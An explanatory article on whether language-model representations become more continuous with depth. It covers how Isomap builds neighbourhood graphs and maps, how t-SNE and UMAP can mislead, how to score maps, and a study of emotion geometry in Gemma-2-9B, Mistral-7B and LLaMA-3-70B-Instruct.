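# Smoothness and continuity of neural network representations across layers, measured with Isomap and related methods

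## What it means for a representation to be smooth or continuous

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the input's activation at that layer, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A thousand inputs therefore give a thousand points at every layer, and researchers study the shape those points form. Some sets of points form clumps with empty space between them, while others form curves or surfaces along which a property of the input, such as the date a sentence mentions, changes gradually.

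A recurring idea in this research is that the shapes formed by a network's representations become more continuous in layers further from the input. On this view, representations form scattered groups in early layers and a connected shape that varies gradually in late layers. One way to test this is to plot each layer's points with a projection that keeps neighbours together, such as Isomap. The results so far disagree, partly because "smoother" can mean several things.

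### From text to a cloud of points

Current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each token in a table. This vector is the token's embedding. What follows is a long addition, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each block of the network contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector already there:

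vector after block *n* = vector after block *n* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last block, a step called unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Papers on representations usually count one block as one layer.

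In the phrase "3 March", the vector for "March" starts out the same as it would after any other day, apart from any adjustment for its position in the sentence. Attention can then add information about the "3", after which the activation at "March" may differ between "3 March" and "20 March".

The activations of many inputs at one layer form a point cloud, and the experimenter chooses which activations to include. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded activations at six places inside every block of GPT-2. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each, which gave them 131,072 points at each place. Other experimenters keep only the last token of each prompt, because the model predicts the next token from that token's vector alone.

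The points often seem to lie on or near a manifold, which is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks flat up close. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) gives the classic example, a set of 698 images of one face. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, so it is a point in 4,096 dimensions. Only the left-right pose, the up-down pose and the direction of the light varied, so the images lie on a three-dimensional manifold inside that larger space.

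### Four things that "smoother" can mean

For example, the inputs could be the dates of a 365-day year, with one activation per date at a given layer. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define the distance between dates *x* and *y* as the smaller of |*x* − *y*| and 365 − |*x* − *y*|, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart. This distance makes the year a loop, and they found that one of OpenAI's text-embedding models places the dates roughly around a loop.

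In the simplest sense, a representation is smoother when its cloud of points has fewer gaps. One can measure this by linking each point to those nearby and counting the connected pieces. The count does not depend on what the points represent. Suppose a layer spaces the 365 dates evenly around a ring but orders them by day of the month: 3 January, 3 February and so on to 3 December, then 4 January. The ring has no gaps, but 3 March sits between 3 February and 3 April, while 4 March is 12 places away.

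People who call a representation continuous usually also mean that nearby values of a known variable get nearby activations. Modell and colleagues formalize this as the continuous correspondence hypothesis, which posits a continuous, invertible map from a feature's values to directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, a circle of values must produce a loop, and an interval must produce a curve. A set of separate values produces separate points, so a representation can have gaps even when the correspondence is good. For example, if the sample contains only dates in January and July, the activations will form two separate arcs even if the layer places consecutive days next to each other.

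Flatness concerns how much the shape bends within a small patch, so a representation can be flat without being connected or in order. If each month were a short straight rod, far from the other eleven, with its days in random order along it, every patch would be flat, but the cloud would be in twelve pieces and the calendar order would be lost. Conversely, the loops and curves that Modell and colleagues plotted bend through extra dimensions but keep roughly the right order. This bending may be useful. A simple arc lets the next layer recover the value itself by a linear projection, while a path that winds through *p* + 2 dimensions can let it recover any polynomial of the value up to degree *p*. In image networks, *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) reported a sharp increase in curvature in the final layers, whereas some earlier work had described manifolds that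 flatten with depth.

Finally, "smoother" can mean that the path of one input across layers, or of one sentence from token to token, bends less. This is separate from whether the points at a given layer form a continuous shape. If every layer shifts all 365 dates by the same vector, the paths are straight, but any gaps between the dates remain. If the layers instead repeatedly turn a perfect calendar ring a quarter of the way round and back, the ring stays intact at every layer, but each date's path zigzags. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that the activations of successive layers correlate at above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and more strongly in later ones. This is probably partly because each layer adds to a running sum, and as the vector grows, an addition of a given size changes its direction less.

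### A sample and a scale

A finite point cloud is never literally continuous, because there are gaps between its points. More data would not close these gaps in a language model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) points out that a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow only finitely many prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts get different last-token activations unless the weights lie in a set of measure zero, which random initialisation and ordinary training avoid with probability one.

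Every layer satisfies the textbook definition of continuity, so the definition can't distinguish between layers. It requires that for any tolerance ε there is some δ such that dates less than δ apart have activations less than ε apart. If δ is half a day, the only date within δ of 3 March is 3 March itself, so the condition holds even if the activations are scattered at random.

In practice, testing for continuity means comparing distances between points, and the result depends on the sample and the threshold. Suppose a layer represents the 365 dates of the year as evenly spaced points on a ring of radius 1. Neighbouring dates are then about 0.017 apart. If we link all pairs closer than 0.02, the points form a single piece, but if we lower the threshold to 0.01, they form 365 pieces. If we return to 0.02 but sample only the first of each month, we get twelve pieces from the same layer. Scale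 also matters when we compare layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances between last-token activations in GPT-2 Small grow with depth. Activations also tend to increase in magnitude with depth, so larger distances alone don't show that later layers have wider gaps relative to the size of the cloud of points. A fair test has to measure gaps relative to that size, or link each point to a fixed number of neighbours at every layer.

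The continuity of a cloud of sampled points is also different from the continuity of the network. Each layer of a typical transformer is already a continuous function of its input. For transformers whose MLPs use a smooth function such as GELU or tanh, Nikolaou and colleagues prove the stronger result that the last activation is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings, which means that a convergent power series describes it around every point. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, an essay on simpler networks, explains geometrically that a tanh layer with equally many inputs and outputs and an invertible weight matrix stretches and squashes space without cutting it, so a connected set stays connected. Depth therefore cannot make a discontinuous function continuous, but it can change how steep the function is. If a layer stretches a narrow strip a hundredfold and shrinks everything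 on either side, the sampled points end up in two clumps even though the function has no jump.

The function a language model computes behaves in an orderly way between real tokens, although text never supplies such inputs. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained models on tokens with a fractional "duration", which scales how much a token counts in attention. One prompt asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits a sentence with four "apple" tokens mentions. As the experimenters varied the duration of those tokens, the model's most likely answer moved through the numbers from 1 to 4. The models also treated embeddings halfway between two words as meaningful.

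That does not mean every curve fitted through real activations is meaningful. The days of the week are the best-studied cautionary example. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the seven days form a circle in calendar order, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth closed curve through them. They then moved the weekday token's activation at layer 2 around the curve in equal increments and recorded the effect near the output. The effect was small near each weekday and large between weekdays, forming a staircase with seven steps. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, too little to fill the 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent weekdays, although time of day would be the natural thing to find there. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as far.

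When the same researchers made the change at layer 28, close to the output, the response was much smoother. They attribute this to how few layers remain to amplify or suppress a difference before the output scores. A smooth response in a late layer is therefore weak evidence for a continuous representation. Weekdays may be an unfair test, though, because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a variable such as colour behaves the same way.

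### The hypothesis and the reasons for doubting it

A testable version of the hypothesis uses a fixed set of inputs, a variable whose values are known, and a fixed rule for which points count as neighbours. It predicts that, from early layers to late ones, the cloud of points will have fewer separate pieces and the points' positions along it will agree better with the variable. These predictions are about gaps and correspondence, not flatness or the paths of single inputs.

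One reason to expect such a trend comes from the architecture. If dates are read at the month token, the embeddings give only twelve distinct points (ignoring position), because "March" has the same embedding in every date. Only later layers can spread these into 365 points. A rise in continuity from the embedding to the first few layers is therefore poor evidence of anything the model learned. Comparing layers is more informative once attention has combined the day with the month.

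*Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues, 2012) makes a more substantial argument, though it predates transformers. It conjectured that deeper layers separate the underlying causes of variation in the data, such as a face's identity and its lighting, and that this unfolds the manifolds on which the data lie and makes them smoother. The researchers trained small generative networks on handwritten digits and faces, took points midway between two examples, and turned those points back into images. A midpoint between two faces showed two overlapping mouths in pixel space, but only one mouth at the second hidden layer. This is decent evidence that the space between examples fills up with plausible images, but weaker evidence for gradual change, because between examples of different classes the images in the deeper layer almost jumped from one class to the other.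 Training also did not push these networks to settle on one answer.

The main reason to expect the opposite trend is that a language model has to produce a next token. The unembedding divides the space of final activations into regions, one for each token that can score highest, and training rewards activations that land well inside the right region. In three models, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations form a diffuse cloud at the start, a connected cloud in the middle layers and separate clusters at the end. Smoothness in the final layer is even less likely for dates. What follows "3 March" in a sentence, perhaps a comma or a year, hardly depends on the date, so training does little to preserve the structure of the calendar there.

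The pressure towards clusters has limits, however. A model outputs probabilities, so when the text leaves two continuations open, the activation can stay near the border between their regions. In some networks, clusters also merge quite late. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), activations of the model Qwen3-4B during addition formed ten groups of ten subgroups through layers 1 to 23 and collapsed into one elliptical shape at layer 24. In the last layers the plot split again into separate curves, which the paper attributes to the projection, a version of UMAP that resists large movements between successive layers. Whether representations become more or less continuous with depth may also depend on the activation function. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) found that they tended to become more continuous in networks whose activation functions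 treat all directions alike, and less continuous in networks whose functions favour particular axes.

### From manifold learning to network layers

In December 2000, the journal *Science* published two methods for recovering a manifold from scattered points: Isomap, from Tenenbaum and colleagues, and locally linear embedding, from Roweis and Saul's *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*. Both methods were applied to raw data such as pixels and word counts. Roweis and Saul, for example, arranged 5,000 words in a "continuous semantic space" according to the encyclopedia articles in which they occurred. By 2012, Bengio and colleagues were comparing the layers of a network. In 2023, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, by Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, tracked the shape of the data through large transformers, where it first expanded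 into many dimensions and then contracted. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used Isomap to draw the internal representations of a transformer trained on facts with a cyclic order. It used Isomap rather than principal component analysis, which projects points onto the straight directions of greatest variance and can collapse or stretch a ring.

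## How Isomap works and how to compare layers with it

Isomap (isometric feature mapping) makes a low-dimensional map of a set of points. It first estimates the geodesic distance between every pair of points, which is the distance along the shape the points form. For example, if the dates of a year lie on a ring of radius 1, two dates half a year apart are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the ring. Isomap then places the points on the map so that the straight-line distances between them match the estimated geodesic distances as closely as possible.

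### From links to a map

Tenenbaum and colleagues gave two rules for linking points. The radius rule links every pair closer than a chosen distance ε, while the nearest-neighbour rule links each point to the K points closest to it. Each link's length is the straight-line distance between its two points. The links form the neighbourhood graph, and the algorithm finds the shortest path through it between every pair of points. Straight-line distance is close to geodesic distance when points are near each other, so adding up short links gives a fair estimate of the geodesic distance between distant points.

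Five points spaced 45 degrees apart on a half circle of radius 1 show how much depends on ε. In a straight line, neighbouring points are 0.77 apart, points two steps apart are separated by 1.41, points three steps apart by 1.85, and the two ends by 2. Along the arc, the ends are 3.14 apart.

| Links shorter than | Shortest route between the ends | Length | Length ÷ straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
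| 0.7 | no route | infinite | – |
| 1 | four links of 0.77 | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| 1.5 | two links of 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 1.9 | one link of 1.85 and one of 0.77 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| 2.1 | one direct link | 2.00 | 1.00 |

An estimate from a finite number of points is always less than the true length, π (about 3.14), because the straight links cut across the curve, and longer links cut off more of it. More points allow shorter links. With 181 points, one degree apart, the estimate is within 0.0001 of π.

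The last step turns the table of route lengths into coordinates by classical multidimensional scaling (classical MDS), a much older method. If D² is the table with every entry squared, and J is the matrix I − 11ᵀ/n for n points, the method computes

B = −½ J D² J

This double centring subtracts the average of each row and each column and adds back the average of the whole table. The squared distance between two points yᵢ and yⱼ equals |yᵢ|² + |yⱼ|² − 2yᵢ·yⱼ. For points centred on the origin, double centring removes the two squared lengths, and the factor of −½ leaves the inner product yᵢ·yⱼ. The inner products determine the positions up to rotation and reflection. To get coordinates, the method takes the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each scaled eigenvector gives one coordinate for every point.

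For the half circle with ε = 1, every route is a whole number of steps of length 0.77. Measured in steps, the squared distance between the two ends is 16, the average of each end's row is 6 and the overall average is 4, so B's entry for that pair is −½(16 − 6 − 6 + 4) = −4. This equals −2 × 2, the inner product of points two steps either side of a centre. B has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so Isomap unrolls the arc into a straight line, with the five points at −1.53, −0.77, 0, 0.77 and 1.53. With ε = 2.1, every pair has a direct link, and the map is the original half circle.

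On the 698 face images, Tenenbaum and colleagues ran Isomap with six neighbours per point. The resulting coordinates correlated with the true settings at 0.99 for left-right pose, 0.90 for up-down pose and 0.92 for lighting direction. They also proved that graph distances become arbitrarily accurate as the points become denser, provided the links are short enough. To keep the underestimate below a fraction λ, the proof requires a link length ε ≤ (2/π)r√(24λ), where r is the radius of the manifold's tightest bend. For a circle of radius 1 and an error of 5%, the maximum link length is 0.70. The proof also requires the links to be shorter than the gap between separate folds.

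The guarantee for the finished map is narrower, covering only manifolds that can be unrolled without stretching into a flat region with no holes or dents. A ring fails this condition, which matters for calendar dates. Isomap still maps a densely and evenly sampled ring to a circle, but it distorts the distances. For a ring of radius 1, the coordinates from the two largest eigenvalues form a circle of radius √2. Compared with distances along the original ring, neighbouring dates are 41% too far apart and opposite dates are 10% too close together.

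### What other projections preserve

Classical MDS gives the same map as principal component analysis (PCA) when its input is straight-line distances, so Isomap differs from PCA only in measuring distances along a graph. If PCA reduces the half circle to one axis, the five points stay in order, but the gaps between them become 0.29, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.29. If PCA reduced a full ring to one axis, spring and autumn dates would overlap.

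Papers on language models often use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) instead. It converts distances from point *i* into probabilities that each other point *j* is its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

t-SNE chooses the width σᵢ for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. t-SNE then averages the two directions to get one value pᵢⱼ per pair. It gives each pair on the map a similarity qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) and moves the points to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). Separating true neighbours increases this sum a lot, while misplacing distant points has little effect because their pᵢⱼ is close to zero. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also builds its map from neighbourhoods, with a related loss function.

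This makes t-SNE a poor way to measure gaps. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible t-SNE maps unchanged. A large constant makes all distances nearly equal, so any dataset with clear clusters has an "impostor" dataset with almost no clusters and exactly the same maps. They built an impostor for a dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two plots were almost indistinguishable. One therefore can't read the size of a gap from a t-SNE plot, and comparing layers requires that size. The clusters in a typical plot aren't necessarily false, since the impostor keeps the same order of nearest neighbours. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in UMAP plots are unreliable too.

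UMAP also tends to find structure in noise, which is a problem with small samples. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, advises care with fewer than 500 points, and a study with one activation per calendar date has only 365.

Linear maps are not better than nonlinear ones overall. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) compared t-SNE with PCA, a linear method, on twelve large datasets. t-SNE represented small neighbourhoods better on all twelve. PCA represented large ones better on seven, with the crossover at neighbourhoods of roughly 9 to 20% of the points. On one of the other five, t-SNE was slightly better globally as well. Isomap has an advantage for checking whether a layer's cloud of points is connected, because it computes long distances from an explicit graph that one can inspect before plotting anything.

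### When the graph falls apart

That inspection matters most when the points form separate groups. For example, suppose there are two nearly parallel rods, each a row of eleven points spaced 1 apart. The rods are 3 apart at their left ends and diverge very slightly towards the right. If each point links to its two nearest neighbours, every link stays within a rod. The graph then has two pieces with an infinite distance between them, so classical MDS cannot use the table of distances.

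Researchers and programs handle a disconnected neighbourhood graph in different ways. Tenenbaum and colleagues suggested deleting the points outside the largest piece, which is sensible when those points are a few outliers. By default, vegan, a package for the statistics language R, stops with an error, but users can tell it to analyse only the largest piece. *Estimating degrees of freedom in motor systems* analyses each piece separately.

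The Python library scikit-learn joins the pieces. Its Isomap code, in *_isomap.py*, uses five neighbours by default. It prints a warning and then calls a repair function in *graph.py*. For every pair of pieces, this function adds one link between their two closest points, a fix that its documentation calls "hacky". For the rods, it adds a single link of length 3 at the left. The route between the two right-hand ends now runs along one rod, across the link and back along the other, for a total of about 23. Isomap therefore places all 22 points on one straight line. The right-hand ends are at opposite ends of this map, although they are only slightly more than 3 apart in the original space. The only trace of the gap is one step three times as long as the others, which a reader could easily mistake for thin sampling if the points were noisy.

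A study that ignores the warning could report a continuous curve where the layer has two clusters. Deleting the smaller pieces also biases the comparison toward continuity. If early layers are fragmented, as hypothesized, deletion removes most of the evidence of fragmentation there and leaves late layers nearly complete, so the two maps show different inputs and both look connected.

The nearest-neighbour rule can also hide a gap without any repair. Once K reaches the number of points in a group, each point has too few neighbours inside the group and must link to one outside it. At the embedding layer, for example, the month tokens of 365 dates share twelve positions, one for each month, and the graph has twelve pieces for every K up to 27. At K = 28, February's 28 points have to link to another month, although the layer has not changed. It is safer to count the pieces at several values of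 K and record the lengths of the links that join them.

### Short circuits and the dispute over stability

Links that are too long cause the opposite error. A short circuit is a link between points that lie close together in space but far apart along the manifold. The usual example is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, where one wrong link between two turns lets many routes skip a whole turn.

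Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, argued that this makes Isomap unreliable. They took the Swiss roll that Tenenbaum and colleagues had used, with 1,000 points and a radius of ε = 5, and added noise to each coordinate with a standard deviation of 2% of the shortest side of the data's bounding box. The new map had gross folds. They argued that choosing a good radius requires knowing the manifold's shape in advance, which users of Isomap don't. They also disputed that the method was new, since researchers flattening maps of the brain's surface had already combined geodesic distances with multidimensional scaling. The manual for vegan's *Isometric Feature Mapping Ordination* credits an ecologist, De'ath, with essentially the same algorithm in 1999.

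In their published reply, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed that the same amount of noise was harmless with a radius between 4.3 and 4.6. They also described how to find such a radius without knowing the shape, by trying many radii and plotting the share of points left out of the graph's largest piece and the mismatch between graph distances and map distances. On the noisy roll, radii between 3.5 and 4.6 gave a mismatch of at most 0.01, while ε = 5 gave 0.25. The procedure worked until the noise reached about 12% of the distance between turns of the roll with 1,000 points, and about 20% with 2,000 points. They defended Isomap's novelty by arguing that it has to infer connections from loose points, while brain-flattening methods start from a mesh with known connections.

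The reply is convincing about the Swiss roll but only partly reassuring about activations. It shows that Isomap can be unstable at one radius without being unstable over a range, and that scanning a range can reveal the difference. But a low mismatch doesn't prove that the graph is right. The repaired graph of the two rods fits a line almost perfectly, and a half circle with every pair of points linked fits a plane perfectly even though its route lengths are wrong. Tenenbaum and colleagues left open the case where noise is so strong that shrinking the neighbourhood can't remove the short circuits. *Contagion Dynamics for Manifold Learning* (2020) reports that sometimes no value of K or ε avoids short circuits in sparse, noisy data. It proposes replacing route lengths with the time an imaginary contagion takes to spread, where a point catches it only after a large enough share of its neighbours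 have, so a single false link has little effect.

When the points lie evenly on one manifold, a careful choice of neighbourhood size can avoid both fragmentation and short circuits, according to *Isometric Multi-Manifolds Learning* (2009). Without a manifold structure, results are very sensitive to the settings, according to the vegan manual. The comparison is partly meant to find out whether an early layer has such a structure, and a map that changes completely between K = 8 and K = 12 may indicate that it doesn't.

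### Scoring a map

The mismatch in that exchange is the residual variance, which Tenenbaum and colleagues define as

residual variance = 1 − R²(D_G, D_Y)

Here D_G is the table of graph distances, D_Y is the table of straight-line distances on the map, and R is the ordinary correlation between their entries. For the half circle, a one-dimensional Isomap map with ε = 1 has a residual variance of 0. A one-dimensional PCA map has a residual variance of about 0.08, measured against the straight-line distances between the original points, which PCA is meant to reproduce. Plotting residual variance against the number of map dimensions usually gives a curve with an elbow, and the elbow's position is a rough estimate of the intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which the cloud varies locally).

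Two other scores ask whether the map keeps the right neighbours. Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, define them for N points and neighbourhoods of *k* points as follows:

trustworthiness = 1 − c Σᵢ Σⱼ∈U(i) (r(i,j) − k)

projection continuity = 1 − c Σᵢ Σⱼ∈V(i) (r̂(i,j) − k)

where c = 2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))

U(i) holds the false neighbours of point *i*. The map puts them among its *k* nearest points, although at least *k* other points were closer to it originally. The rank r(i,j) is 1 if *j* was originally the closest point to *i*, 2 if it was the second closest, and so on. V(i) holds the missed neighbours, which started out among the *k* nearest but drop out of that group on the map, and r̂(i,j) is the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i* on the map. The constant c scales the penalty so that trustworthiness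 would be 0 if every point's *k* nearest neighbours on the map were its *k* furthest points in the original space (for *k* below N/2).

High trustworthiness scores are easier to get than the scale suggests, because random neighbourhoods score about 0.5 rather than 0. With 100 points and *k* = 5, trustworthiness is still 0.957 when one of each point's five neighbours in the map is really its 25th nearest in the original space. The score of a random projection is a useful baseline to report alongside.

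The two scores trade off against each other whenever the map has too few dimensions. *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* (Venna et al., 2010) illustrates this with the surface of a sphere. Cutting the sphere open and spreading it out creates few false neighbours but separates points on either side of the cut. Squashing it flat keeps neighbours together but puts points from the front and back in the same place. Isomap does not avoid this trade-off. Venna and Kaski compared two-dimensional maps of 1,278 samples of human gene activity, a dataset with no apparent low-dimensional structure, and found that Isomap's trustworthiness was similar to PCA's.

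All three numbers measure how faithful the map is, so a layer whose points are fragmented can still score well. For example, if the points form seven clumps in a plane, a two-dimensional copy of them has trustworthiness and projection continuity of exactly 1. If projection continuity rises from layer 2 to layer 20, then layer 20 is easier to map faithfully, but it may still have more gaps.

The ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance is more informative about the layer itself. It is 1 for a flat, densely sampled sheet and π/2, or about 1.57, for the ends of a half circle. It doesn't change when a layer doubles all its activations. However, it can still mislead, because structureless noise can look more curved than a half circle. In pure noise with thousands of dimensions, all pairs of points are about the same distance apart. Two points without a direct link then need at least two hops,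 each about as long as the straight line between them, so their ratio is at least about 2.

### What noise and large coordinates do to distances

Language model activations have thousands of coordinates, and small disturbances in each one add up. If independent noise with standard deviation σ affects each of D coordinates, the squared distance between two points grows by 2Dσ² on average. For the ring of 365 dates with radius 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, noise of 0.01 per coordinate increases squared distances by about 0.82. The distance between consecutive dates grows from 0.017 to about 0.91, while the distance between opposite dates grows only from 2 to 2.2.

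Noise also changes the order of the neighbours. Its contribution to squared distance varies by about 0.018 from pair to pair, as much as the squared distance between dates eight days apart, so the graph links a date to others from the surrounding week or so, in no particular order. Routes also become far too long. Every link is now about 0.9 long whether it covers one day or nine, so a route of twenty links halfway round the ring measures roughly 18 instead of 3.14. The ring may still appear on the map, but its geodesic ratio is meaningless. The average increase affects t-SNE less, because adding a constant to squared distances doesn't change its result, but for the same reason t-SNE hides the size of gaps.

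Averaging the activations from several sentences for each date reduces noise, but it also hides how widely those activations spread and whether they fill the space between dates. Another option is to keep only the leading principal components before building the graph. That can work well, but *UMAP* notes that PCA destroys much of the manifold structure in COIL-100, a collection of object photographs. With either option, every layer needs the same preprocessing.

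Averages shouldn't go into the same graph as the individual activations they summarise. In high dimensions, two points in a diffuse cloud are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as they are from the cloud's centre. Bergam and colleagues added one point at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters, and the t-SNE plot no longer showed the clusters. In Isomap, such a point would be a near neighbour of almost every other point, so adding a single average could join all the pieces of the graph.

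When inputs are sampled unevenly, the same K or radius can connect one part of the data and disconnect another. Suppose a dataset has ten sentences for each January date and one for each July date. With K = 5, each January sentence may link only to others about the same date, which would split January into 31 disconnected pieces while July stays connected. A fixed radius avoids links across large gaps but may leave July's points isolated. Using the same number of inputs for each value of the variable removes most of the problem, as long as K is larger than the number of repeats.

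In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. If such a coordinate has the same value for all inputs, it cancels out of every straight-line distance. If it equals 0 in half the sentences and 100 in the other half, perhaps because of punctuation, it splits a ring of radius 1 into two rings 100 apart, and the graph falls into two pieces unrelated to dates. Scaling every activation to length 1 doesn't necessarily help, because the ring's radius then depends on the large coordinate. The radius is about 0.01 when the coordinate is 100 and about 0.02 when it is 50, so any variation in the coordinate distorts the ring. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation shrinks the large ones but also enlarges coordinates that are mostly noise. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with the few largest coordinates removed.

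### Comparing an early layer with a late one

A fair comparison changes only the layer. It uses the same sentences at every layer and reads the activation at the same token, such as the month in "3 March". That token has to be at or after the last piece of information of interest, because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The comparison should also start at a layer where attention has already combined the day with the month.

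For the main analysis, the mildest normalisation is to subtract the layer's average activation and divide all distances by their typical size. This preserves the shape and makes a given radius comparable across layers. It has no effect under the nearest-neighbour rule, because multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change each point's nearest neighbours. Unit-length scaling and per-coordinate scaling do change the shape, so they belong in a second analysis, reported next to the first.

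At each layer and for a range of K, say from 5 to 50, the experimenter then counts the disconnected pieces of the graph before any repair. A separate measure, such as the rank correlation between graph distances and calendar distances, shows how well the layer corresponds to the variable. Both measures are computed from the activations and don't depend on the quality of a two-dimensional map. If the graph is in pieces, the experimenter also has to state how the correlation treats pairs with no route between them. Ranking these as the most distant pairs avoids inflating a fragmented layer's score, which dropping them would do.

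One unlucky link can alter thousands of routes, so sampling error is easy to underestimate. Repeating the analysis on many random subsets, each with perhaps 80% of the dates, shows how much the results vary. The subsets should leave out whole dates, because ten sentences about 3 March are not independent evidence about the calendar. The usual bootstrap works badly because it draws with replacement, which creates exact duplicates that use up one another's neighbour links. Subsets also reduce computing time. For the 131,072 points that Ning and colleagues recorded at each place in GPT-2, a full distance table would have 17 billion entries, and the simplest shortest-path algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points.

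An experimenter can test whether the correlation could have arisen by chance by shuffling the date labels, perhaps a thousand times, and recomputing the correlation each time on the same graph. Using the same shuffles at every layer also gives a chance distribution for the difference in correlation between an early and a late layer. Shuffling can't test for gaps, because the number of pieces in the graph doesn't depend on the labels.

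An untrained network with the same architecture but random weights, given the same sentences, helps with both. Shared words, token position and the mixing done by attention already give its activations some structure, which can change with depth. If the graph goes from twelve pieces to one between layers 2 and 20 in both the trained and untrained models, training may not be the cause. A correlation with the calendar that rises only in the trained model would be much better evidence that the model has learned to arrange the dates.

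## Emotions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama

Emotions make a useful test because psychologists have already mapped them. Two of the main dimensions in how people judge the meanings of words are valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle on these two axes. More recently, researchers have often drawn a V instead, with neutral feelings at the bottom, because very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense.

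Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, ran Isomap at every layer of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, then repeated the study on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They found that all three models arrange emotions roughly as people do, though in Mistral and LLaMA the match appears mostly in later layers. The study is much weaker evidence about continuity, mainly because each point on its maps represents a whole emotion rather than a single text.

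### From comments to distances

The texts came from GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments that human raters labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Choi and Weber kept the comments with a single label on which several raters agreed, about 83% of the total. They asked each model to pick the emotion from a shuffled list. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the prompt to get one vector per comment.

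Choi and Weber mapped only the comments that the model labelled correctly, which were between 14% and 21% of the total. Random guessing among the 28 labels would get under 4%. They kept only emotions with at least 100 correctly labelled comments, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. They also tried Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, but neither labelled enough comments correctly.

For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear probe to tell the two apart, using equal numbers of comments from each. They used 80% of the comments for training and the rest for testing. They took the test accuracy as the distance between the two emotions, so emotions that the probe separates easily are far apart. For the rarest emotions, the test set had only about 40 comments, so a single comment changes the distance by 0.025. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.05.

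### What changes with depth

In Mistral, the average accuracy ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89 and peaked at layer 27 of 32. In Gemma, it was above 0.9 at every layer and peaked at layer 20 of 42. Accuracy dipped slightly in the last layers of both models. Gemma's high accuracy in the earliest layers suggests that much of the separation comes from single words, such as "thanks" in comments expressing gratitude.

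Higher probe accuracy doesn't show whether there are gaps between emotions. If comments lay evenly along a line from sad to happy, and raters labeled one half "sadness" and the other half "joy", a probe could separate the two labels almost perfectly without a gap between them. Two tight clusters far apart would give the same accuracy.

The comparison with human ratings is more informative. Choi and Weber made a two-dimensional map of each layer with classical MDS and compared it with valence and arousal scores from ANEW (Affective Norms for English Words), which has ratings for 17 of the 28 labels. They rotated and scaled the map X to fit the ratings Y as well as possible, with both centred on zero, and computed

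R² = 1 − ‖aXR − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

where R is the rotation and *a* is the scale. They then shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and counted a layer as aligned if its R² was significantly higher than the shuffled values at the 5% level.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 42 | 32 | 80 |
| Comments labelled correctly | 19.4% | 13.7% | 21.3% |
| Aligned layers, classical MDS | 36 | 17 | 34 |
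| Aligned layers, UMAP | 41 | 10 | 34 |

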